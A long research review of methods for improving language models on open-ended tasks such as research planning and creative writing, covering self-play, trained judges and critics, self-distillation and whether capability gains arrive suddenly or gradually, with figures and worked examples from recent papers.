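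Training lowered Qwen3-8B's score when either of two safeguards was removed. Without the checks on tasks in step 2, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that did not draw on the article, and after three rounds the model scored 37.4, slightly below its starting point. The Judge also tended to give long answers higher scores, so Kwan and colleagues reduced the score of any answer over 1,024 tokens. With this penalty, a 1,536-token answer that meets every criterion gets 0.525, less than a 1,000-token answer that meets 60% of them. Without it, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, cut back its reasoning to make room for them, and ended at 32.8.

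Part of the improvement came from learning to search. Kwan and colleagues note that the models learned the format for multi-turn search only in the first round, so some of the early gain may reflect better use of a tool rather than better judgment. To see what changed after that, they combined the searches of one version of Qwen3-8B with the writing of another. On scholarly questions, using the third-round model's searches raised the first-round score by 2.2 points, and using its writing with the first-round searches raised it by 3.5 points. So the model had also become better at writing an answer from the same material.

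Qwen3-8B seems to have needed practice at writing to get better at it. In Kwan and colleagues' experiments, its creative writing score rose from 24.9 to 28.4 when the training included writing tasks, but fell from 24.9 to 20.3 when they were left out. This counts against the paper's suggestion that practice with factual documents builds skills that carry over to creative writing, and it fits Greenblatt's view that taste doesn't transfer well between fields.

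### How good the model's own grades are

A similar method, POP, gives more evidence about whether a model can grade its own answers. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-2.5-7B read a medical article, a book description or a web page and write a question with a reference answer. The model then answered the question up to 32 times without seeing the text. Given the text again, it wrote up to five criteria and scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each one.

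For each question, POP trains on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the worse one. To keep the model from just learning to write longer answers, the researchers dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 words.

They checked the grades by having GPT-4o mini write its own rubrics and score the same medical answers. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But 85% of the time, GPT-4o mini ranked the model's top-graded answer at least as high as its lowest-graded one. This suggests a judge can often distinguish a very good answer from a very bad one even when it can't put all 32 in order. Training on randomly chosen pairs worked less well, probably because the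 grades are least reliable for answers of similar quality.

Access to the source text helped less than one might expect. Without it, the correlation was 0.33 and the model got 82% of the pairs right. One published example suggests why. The question, based on a paper about bacterial enzymes, asked which enzymes could break down a certain component of RNA "given the context of the paper". The solver couldn't see the paper or search for it, yet a heavily weighted criterion required the names of four enzymes from it. A criterion that no answer can meet can't separate good answers from bad ones. SCOPE's Solver has some chance of finding such facts.

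Huang and colleagues also compared the model's grades with grades based on criteria that medical experts had written for HealthBench, a test of health advice. Here the model had no source text, and the correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.27. In 79% of cases, the answer the model graded highest ranked at least as high under the experts' criteria as the one it graded lowest. A language model applied those criteria, so although the paper calls this a human study, it doesn't show what the experts would have thought of the answers.

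POP's gains were smaller than SCOPE's. On health advice, the base model's score rose from 26.7 to 29.6, and the score of the version already trained as an assistant rose from 40.4 to 41.1. In creative writing, the two models gained 2 and 3 points. GPT-4.1 mini graded these tests, but its preferences can't explain the models' gains on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit. The base model's score there rose from 31.8% to 36.7%, and the assistant's from 70.3% to 72.3%.

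Better grading might not have helped much. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the criteria and grade the answers, the trained model was about as good at health advice as before. They suspect that a stronger judge would matter more for methods that learn from every answer, not just the best and worst.

### Finding the writer with missing information

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with SpyRL, which turns writing into a party game. Five copies of a model each summarise a report, but one copy, the spy, receives the report with 20% of the text missing. The players read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. Because the researchers chose the spy, they know whether each vote is right.

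A player earns a reward for voting correctly. The rewards for writing depend on how many votes each player receives:

spy's reward = −β(s − a)

other player's reward = (β/4)(s − a) − λ(v − a)

Here s is the number of votes against the spy, v is the number against a given other player, and a is the average number against the four players who saw the full report. The weights β and λ set how much each part counts. Suppose β and λ are both 1, three players vote against the spy, and two vote against Anna, who saw the full report. Then a is 2/4, or 0.5.

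| Player | Votes received | Reward for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Anna | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1.125 |

Anna loses out because her summary looked as if she had missed something. The spy usually gets more votes even when it writes well, so the method compares each reward with the recent average for that role. Training alternates between voting and writing. When Wang and colleagues trained both at once on maths problems, the model got worse, probably because poor voters were rewarding poor work.

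Only the reward for voting is fully checkable. The reward for writing depends on the voters' judgment, as in any system with a judge, and the voters could be wrong. Under the published instructions for stories, voters look for shallow ideas, weak structure and clichés, which amounts to a rubric. SpyRL's contribution is a way to train the judge on questions with known answers. This should work well for summaries, since a summary that omits a fifth of a report is usually worse. Whether it works for fiction is less clear, because a writer who sees only part of the prompt might still write the best story.

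Still, the votes tracked quality to some extent. Over 100 games, the more votes players received, the lower GPT-4o tended to rank their work. GPT-4o also preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's summaries to the untrained model's in 75% of comparisons, and its stories in 76% to 78%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave similar results.

Ten doctoral students also preferred SpyRL's stories when they ranked the output of four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model without knowing which was which. They ranked SpyRL's story above the untrained model's for 80% of the prompts in one set and 85% in another, and above that of the model trained with Absolute Zero for 74% and 72%. Each set had 200 prompts, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. However, each student ranked stories for 40 of the 400 prompts, so apparently only one person judged each prompt, and we can't tell how often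 people would agree with one another.

Wang and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's story overall, the students agreed 91% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the students preferred SpyRL in about 78% of all comparisons, and a judge that always chose SpyRL would have agreed with them that often.

The preference might also have a fairly simple cause. During training, the players are told to use subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, and the model may have learned to do this even without being told. Giving the untrained model the same advice and comparing the stories again would help test this. It would also help to compare stories of equal length, which Wang and colleagues don't report doing.

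Ordinary reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the judge produced stories about as good as SpyRL's. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories in 48% to 49% of comparisons, although the other model had trained for only half as many steps. SpyRL saved about $900 in judging costs, but the comparison provides no evidence that its game brought out ability that a good outside judge would miss.

Training on one kind of task didn't always help with another. Training on summaries improved the model's stories, which won 59% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and training on stories helped slightly with summaries. But SpyRL training on maths made the model's stories worse, and they won only 41%.

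### Training the judge or critic

A fixed judge may stop being useful as the solver improves, because it can't tell answers apart once they all meet every criterion. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the criteria during training. Its system, HOTE, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with references.

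The solver writes eight reports on each question. The judge compares them and adds criteria to reward useful things in some of them and to discourage tricks. It also summarises the solver's common weaknesses. The proposer then looks for material and writes new questions aimed at those weaknesses. Like Absolute Zero's proposer, it gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, provided at least one of the solver's reports avoids the weakness.

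Piao and colleagues describe all three roles as evolving, but the judge's weights stay fixed. The judge is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, almost thirty times as many as the solver. Half of the questions come from an existing training set, and the solver had already learned from examples in that project too. HOTE is therefore partly a way for a small model to learn from a large one.

With HOTE, the solver's average score on three tests of research reports rose from 48.5 to 59.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the existing questions reached 55.4 in the same number of steps, so roughly two thirds of the gain was possible without self-play. But HOTE kept improving after the other methods levelled off, and reached 59.9 after another 200 steps. In a shorter run, progress slowed sooner when the researchers kept either the criteria or the proposer fixed.

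Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic that gives advice instead of scores. They first found that a judge rated larger models' critiques more highly, but a given writer's revisions were barely better with them. Larger writers made much better use of the same critique. So Kim and colleagues trained the critic to help one particular writer.

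Both the critic and the writer start as Qwen3-8B. The writer produces a draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the writer revises the draft once for each critique. A judge, the openly released gpt-oss-120B, reads the draft, each critique and the resulting revision. It gives a high score if the critique points to a real weakness, the writer follows the advice and that part of the text improves. The critic trains on these scores, and then the writer trains with DPO to produce the successful revisions as its first drafts. The cycle runs three times.

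On WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, the writer's score rose from 72.3 to 76.7. Training on revisions from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic raised it to 75.4. Using a critic that was trained on Qwen3-8B's drafts but not updated as the writer improved raised it to 76.0.

An experiment run before the writer was trained shows more directly what it could already do. Revising its drafts without a critique added 1.0 point, and revising them with critiques meant for other drafts added 0.6. Critiques from the trained critic added 2.8. The writer could therefore already produce better texts than its first drafts, but it needed critiques that identified what was wrong with them. The trained critic was the same size as the writer, so an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to spot many of these faults. It isn't clear how many the critic could have spotted before training, because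 the much larger judge guided that training.

Kim and colleagues checked the judge by having Claude Opus 4.8 score the same critiques. Claude and the judge chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. Three students also compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the version trained with the fixed critic to the original model for 42 prompts and the original for 3, with 5 ties. They preferred the version trained with the updated critic to the fixed-critic version by 36 to 5.

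### How much ability the gains suggest

Updating the critic added less than one point on WritingBench, yet the students clearly preferred the result, so people can notice a difference of a few points on such a test. But a win rate only measures how often one text is better than another, and a small improvement in every text could produce a high win rate.

SpyRL's human results allow a rough estimate of what the untrained model could already do. If the quality of each model's stories follows a bell curve with the same spread, and people prefer the trained model's story 80% of the time, then about 12% of the untrained model's stories would be as good as the trained model's average one. With an 85% preference, about 7% would be. Careless or inconsistent ratings would hide some of the difference between the models, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, it seems more likely that training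 made a fairly common success reliable than that it revealed an ability the untrained model almost never showed.

Self-play with SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's score on research plans from 53.9 to 57.7, but a model of this size can evidently do much better on that test. Kwan and colleagues also tested DR Tulu, a research model that other researchers built from Qwen3-8B with examples and rubrics from stronger models, and it scored 68.4. DR Tulu may have learned some of the skill from those stronger models, however. It also scored just 4.4 on creative writing, far below the original model's 24.9, which suggests that training that brings out one open-ended skill can suppress another.

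Style probably accounts for some of the gains on open-ended tests. GPT-5.4 mini graded SCOPE's open-ended tests. It isn't related to the models that served as judges during training, but language models may all tend to give long, detailed answers higher scores. SCOPE's length penalty doesn't rule this out, because an answer could grow from 300 to 1,000 tokens without being penalized. However, the models that gained on open-ended tests also improved by 8 to 14 points on short factual questions with known answers, where length and style should matter much less. The improvement therefore seems real for the research skills of finding and combining facts. The evidence is weaker for choosing a good research question, since none of these methods scored a plan by what happened when someone carried it out.

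All of these experiments trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best current models. In SCOPE, the strongest starting model gained the least, 5.4 points compared with 10.4 for the weakest. A frontier model might also gain less from the same set-up. It already knows much of what is in Wikipedia, so an article would give its judge a smaller advantage. A frontier model playing the spy might also guess the missing fifth of a report well enough to fool the voters. The judge would need sources that the solver doesn't know, such as new papers or the private records of research projects, including failed ones.

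## What distillation keeps, and when gains compound

SCOPE gave its judge an article so that it could recognise good answers. Researchers can also help the model that writes the answers, then train it to write equally good ones without the help. If the improved model can use the same kind of help to do even better, they can repeat the process, and the gains may compound.

### Getting help, then learning to do without it

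AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its neural network takes a Go position and outputs suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. DeepMind (2017) describes the improvement in each round as small, but the improvements accumulated. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the program won 100–0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion.

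In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried to run a similar cycle without an outside check like the rules of Go. In their method, *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

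In one of their tasks, the model gets a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and has to work out where a number ends up after several steps. A model that can follow 8 steps can answer a 16-step question in two halves. Once it has learned to answer 16-step questions directly, it can answer 32-step questions in two halves as well. Ideally, six doublings would take it from one step to 64.

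The model learned this task and four others almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up real-world questions. A research plan may be harder to split, because someone could approve each planned experiment separately and still miss that the project isn't worth doing.

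### When choosing the better answer compounds

The simplest kind of help is a second try. Suppose a model's answer is good with probability p. It writes two answers, a judge chooses one, and the model trains on the chosen answer. The judge matters only when one answer is good and the other is bad, and then it picks the good one with probability q. The chosen answer is good with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

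The first term is the probability that both answers are good, and the second is the probability that only one is good and the judge picks it. Compared with a single try, the probability of a good answer changes by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is zero when q is one half. A judge that guesses at random therefore doesn't improve the model over any number of rounds, and a judge that is usually wrong makes it worse.

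If p is 0.30 and q is 0.8, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.336, so the chosen answer is good 43% of the time. If the model learns to match that rate on its first try, a second round raises it to 57%.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses (q = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Stays good (q = 0.8) | 30% | 43% | 57% | 72% |
| Gets worse (q = 0.8, then 0.65, then 0.55) | 30% | 43% | 50% | 52% |
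| Usually wrong (q = 0.4) | 30% | 26% | 22% | 19% |

These figures assume the model copies the chosen answers perfectly. The second row also assumes the judge stays as accurate as it was at the start. In open-ended work its accuracy could easily fall, since a fixed judge may struggle to tell answers apart as they improve.

The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on every task. Suppose it instead picks correctly 95% of the time on four fifths of the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 80%, and after three rounds the model's average is about 73%, almost the same as in the table. But that average doesn't show that good answers on the remaining fifth of the tasks have fallen from 30% to 4%.

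Training on the chosen answer also discards information about how close the choice was. The model learns the same way from a narrow preference as from an obvious one, so its confidence may no longer match how often it is right.

### Copying a stronger model or copying oneself

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers can fail to improve it much on new problems, even when the judge of correctness is perfect. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times, then fine-tuned it on up to eight of its correct answers to each. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new ones.

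A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on the new problems. The original model reached 74.2% after fine-tuning on that version's correct answers. The original model's own sampled answers were also correct, so the difference between the two sets must lie in how they reached the result. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning produced good answers that the original model could not. But the original model might have produced such answers rarely, so a sample of eight correct ones would mostly contain its usual kind of answer.

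They also tried a stronger teacher, QwQ-32B, but used only problems that the small model had solved at least once. This raised the small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but the original model overtook it when both were given many attempts. A version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 answers from its R1 model did better, solving 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The original model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and still 56.7% within 512.

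The researchers conclude that a teacher extends what a model can do only by adding knowledge, and that learning a better style of reasoning just makes existing ability more reliable. That may be right, but DeepSeek also used at least 25 times as many answers, from a different teacher. The experiments covered only maths and models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The narrower training also reduced the model's variety. The original model had solved 34 of the test problems between 5 and 16 times in 256 attempts. After training on QwQ's answers, it solved 10 of them fewer than 5 times. DeepSeek's version solved all 34 at least 5 times. So copying a stronger model can make a model worse at problems it only occasionally solves, much as reinforcement learning can.

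### A teacher that has read the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the student a question, x, and gave the teacher both the question and an expert's answer to it, c. The student writes its own answer, y. At each token, the teacher works out how likely each possible next token is, given what the expert wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

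L = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer without the expert's help, π(y | x, c) is its probability with the help, and the average is over answers the student writes. This is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

In effect, the student gets a reward for every token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the reward is about −1.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole answer, which provides much less information about where the answer went wrong. However, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from a related loss with the teacher and student swapped.

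Self-distillation depends on how well the model uses help in its prompt, such as an expert's answer. On a test of choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown the expert's answer. The perfect score is unsurprising because the model had just read the answer, but the researchers also checked 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. Smaller models were worse at learning from examples in the prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

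The help can include facts that the model never learned. In another experiment, the teacher received Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Before this training, the model could answer none of the questions about them. After self-distillation, it answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. The knowledge that self-distillation added here came from the articles.

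The student also learned some of the teacher's response patterns. It sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of training fixed this, but an unwanted pattern that runs through the whole answer would be harder to spot and remove.

### When a hint teaches a model to think less

A model that is given the solution has little need to express uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems. Without help, it got 30% right, wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times. With the full solution in the prompt, it got 98% right, wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times.

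The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and its AIME 2024 score fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers written with access to the solution, the score fell to 20.2%. This second version had learned to write as if it knew the solution, which left it less able to notice and correct mistakes.

Kim, Luo and colleagues blame the damage on the loss of expressed doubt. But the answers written with help were also about six times shorter, so part of the damage may have come from less reasoning. Expressed doubt also helps readers, since it can show them which parts of an answer to check.

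SDPO, the self-distillation technique that Epoch AI had asked models to match, had the same problem. It cut the model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%, although it made chemistry answers shorter and better. The researchers argue that a model needs little doubt on a narrow set of familiar tasks, but more on varied or unfamiliar ones. Choosing a research project is probably closer to the varied or unfamiliar tasks.

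A less complete hint seems to do less harm. SDPO lowered the maths scores less when the teacher saw the solution without its long chain of reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues ran one experiment on medical questions using expert answers that contained no reasoning. Self-distillation raised a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its answers by only about a tenth. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5%.

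He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, found that one popular form of self-distillation works for a surprising reason. Its loss at each position starts from

Σ q(v) log[q(v) / p(v)]

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. Minimising this made three Qwen3 models write shorter answers and do worse at maths. The popular form caps each term of the sum at a tiny value, 10⁻⁷, to keep training stable. With the cap, the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, even though its probabilities moved further from the teacher's.

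Suppose the next token must be either "so" or "wait". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher, which is given the solution, gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Without the cap, training would lower the student's probability of "wait" towards 0.2. With the cap, the term for "so" is fixed at the maximum, and training no longer rewards making "so" more likely. He and colleagues show that this changes the target of training. For a token whose term is below the cap, the target is the teacher's probability plus the student's probability multiplied by the teacher's total probability on capped tokens. For "wait", that is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.52. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write "wait", although the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does.

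The size of the cap matters. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a cap of 0.05, which would have no effect at positions where the teacher and student nearly agree.

He and colleagues then trained the models to move away from the teacher. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to about 73%. The model still reached 71.5% when the teacher's hint was the solution to an unrelated problem, so the hint's content can't have helped much. The gain came with much longer answers. When the researchers strengthened this training, the answers grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

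Although the hidden ability looks large, the training seems to have recovered roughly what a user could get by turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, which He and colleagues kept off. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 73.1% with it on.

### Hints that self-play produces

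Expert answers are expensive, and self-play can supply hints without them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, had a proposer search Wikipedia, connect several facts and turn them into a question. The record of its searches shows how to get from the question to the answer. Earlier methods threw this record away, but π-Play shows it to a teacher, while the student sees only the question. The student's training maximises

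chance of a correct answer − λ × KL(student ‖ teacher)

where λ sets how much the teacher's guidance counts. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does, but more slowly.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the student averaged 39.6% on seven tests of factual questions, compared with 37.9% without the teacher's guidance. Showing the teacher half of the search record gave 39.0%, while showing it only the final answer gave 37.7%, no better than no guidance. The content of the hint therefore mattered more here than in He and colleagues' maths experiments. The search record contains facts and useful searches that the student might not find, whereas a teacher that sees only the answer can offer little guidance on how to find it.

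The gains compounded only briefly:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 37.8% | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.4% | 39.0% | 40.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that further rounds added little or nothing. They also say that one round of π-Play matched or beat three rounds of Dr. Zero, a similar method without a teacher. This was true of Qwen3-4B and nearly true of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but Qwen3-8B scored 36.4% after one round of π-Play and 39.3% after three of Dr. Zero. The teacher mostly made learning faster. By the third round, π-Play led Dr. Zero by less than one point on the largest model.

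### Learning from stronger players

In board games, a language model can learn from a program that plays much better than it does. Molfetta and colleagues trained search programs like AlphaGo Zero on four games and turned their searches into written explanations, which compared the chosen move with an alternative and a likely reply. They then used self-distillation, in which the teacher was the language model given the explanation and the student was the same model given only the board, the rules and the legal moves.

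This method, Self-Play Search Distillation, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%. It also improved the model's maths, although the training included no maths. To see how much the search contributed, the researchers repeated the training with moves from a simple rule-based program. The table shows average scores on six maths tests.

| Model | Before | After learning from search | After learning from fixed rules |
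|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 36.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

The simple program produced almost four fifths of the base model's gain in maths, so expert play explains little of it. The model that already reasoned at length gained almost nothing. Both results suggest the training mainly got the base model to use reasoning it had already learned. The language model went through the cycle only once. The search programs had improved over many rounds of play, but nothing the language model learned made them stronger.

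*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of copying a stronger model from the benefit of practice. The researchers had language models invent 26 new two-player games and checked that the games worked as described. Qwen3-32B then played these and three existing games against itself, and smaller models learned to copy its moves and reasoning. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. The model then practised against itself with reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 64.9%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, copying added 16.8 points and practice added 2.8.

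The games mattered less than the teacher's reasoning. When the same teacher solved ordinary maths and logic problems instead, training on its answers raised the 4-billion-parameter student to 60.8%. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the teacher's games and kept only the moves, the student fell to 28.8%, far below its starting score. It had apparently learned to answer without reasoning, even on problems that required it. The games also suited some models better than others. Mistral-Nemo rose from 43.1% to 47.9% with the games but reached 53.7% with the ordinary problems.

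Most of the benefit came from the first thousand or so recorded games, and adding more made no difference. Variety helped more, since going from 4 families of games to 23 with the same amount of data raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. Apparently, a student can pick up a teacher's general way of reasoning quite quickly, but then needs new kinds of problems to learn much more from it.

### Hindsight as a hint

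For research, the most obvious hint is the results of a finished project. A teacher could read them and guide a student that sees only the original proposal.

The maths experiments show how this could go wrong. If the hint reveals that the third idea worked, the teacher has no reason to explore the first two, and a student that copies the teacher could learn to commit to an idea too early. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested already did this. Researchers' notes on why they dropped some ideas and kept others might make a better hint than the results alone, just as π-Play's search records were more useful than the answers.

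## Would gains on open-ended tasks be sudden or uneven?

If training on such notes worked, models that had seemed poor at research for years might become good at it within months. But the jump could be partly an illusion. The models might have been improving all along, unnoticed because every result was still too poor to use.

That would be hidden progress. Unlike a latent capability, it need not be something that better elicitation could bring out of today's models.

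### Fourteen requirements

In 2026, a researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, looked for hidden progress by asking 12 models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment, a small network acts as judge and must identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, take turns revealing the pixels, and each chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts.

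Almost every attempt to reproduce the experiment failed until GPT-5, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, though the ability seems to appear all at once if attempts are judged only by success or failure. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made basic mistakes elsewhere, such as having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo put placeholders where the hardest code should have been. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign defeated the purpose of the experiment by making the lying debater cooperate with the honest one.

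Steady progress on individual requirements can lead to a jump in the chance of meeting all of them. If a task has 14 independent requirements and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all 14 is that probability raised to the 14th power.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
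| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

From the first row to the last, the average number of requirements the model meets rises by less than three, but its rate of full success rises from about 1 in 23 attempts to 7 in 8.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If most of them came from misunderstanding the paper, a model would tend to meet either nearly all the requirements or very few, and full success would track the average more closely. A model could also get stuck on one requirement. If it always meets the other 13, its average is higher than that of the 90% model in the table, but it never succeeds. If Greenblatt is right that taste improves slowly, the same could happen in research, with models getting steadily better at running experiments while still choosing the wrong ones. A rising average therefore signals a coming jump only if models eventually learn to meet every requirement.

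The experiment is also small, with one task and three attempts per model. The newer models may have seen more about the 2018 paper during training. The researcher could write down 14 requirements only because somebody had already done the original experiment, which isn't the case for a new research idea.

In a more open-ended example from METR's November 2026 tests, described in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the grades they gave the designs had improved. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above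 the bar". A count of usable designs would not show this improvement. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so the change is weak evidence of how soon a model will produce a design worth using.

### Whether jumps come from the measure

Researchers had a similar argument about *emergent abilities*, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of scoring method produces many of these jumps. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the models' scores improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more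 than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit. If research judgment has a threshold like that, the faster fall in loss that OpenAI reported for 2026 could take models past it quite abruptly. But the paper tested ordinary benchmarks, and nobody knows whether research judgment has such a threshold.

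Fine-tuning can sometimes show that a model is close to having a skill even though it performs at chance when prompted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task let models beat chance when they were still too weak to do so with prompting alone. With more training examples, even weaker models beat chance. The researchers could sometimes use this pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would beat chance when prompted. So a skill that seems to appear suddenly may have been obtainable with a little training one or two models earlier. However, all four benchmarks had answer keys, and some of the fine-tuning may have taught the skill instead of eliciting it.

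A deeper problem with calling any gain sudden is that no scale for AI ability has equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with a thermometer, on which one degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a small step in score might be a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. It seems more useful to ask when a model becomes good enough for a particular purpose. A model that has a brilliant research idea once in a hundred tries could be valuable to a scientist who can recognise it, but it would be hopeless at running a laboratory unsupervised.

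### What could cause a real jump

When work has to meet a pass mark, people's behaviour can change suddenly even if a model's ability grows smoothly. Suppose a scientist takes ten hours to write a research plan and one hour to check a model's. If 4% of the model's plans are usable, finding a usable one takes 25 hours on average, so writing one is faster. At 23%, finding one takes a little over four hours, and the scientist may well stop writing plans.

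Training on a judge's verdicts adds nothing if the judge is guessing. Once the judge is usually right, the gains can compound and the ability can start to grow faster. The attempts must also differ enough in quality for the judge to tell them apart. The MATS researcher argues that the debate experiment would have looked unsuitable for training in 2023, because the attempts were so far from correct that a checker could hardly have distinguished them. Later models wrote partial programs, and the same 14 requirements could then separate better attempts from worse ones.

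Partial credit can let training improve a model long before the model succeeds at a task. If a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, it meets all of them about once in 16,000 attempts. With a reward only for full success, a group of eight attempts would almost always earn nothing, so reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to learn from. With one point per requirement, most attempts would score between 5 and 9, so training could favour the better ones.

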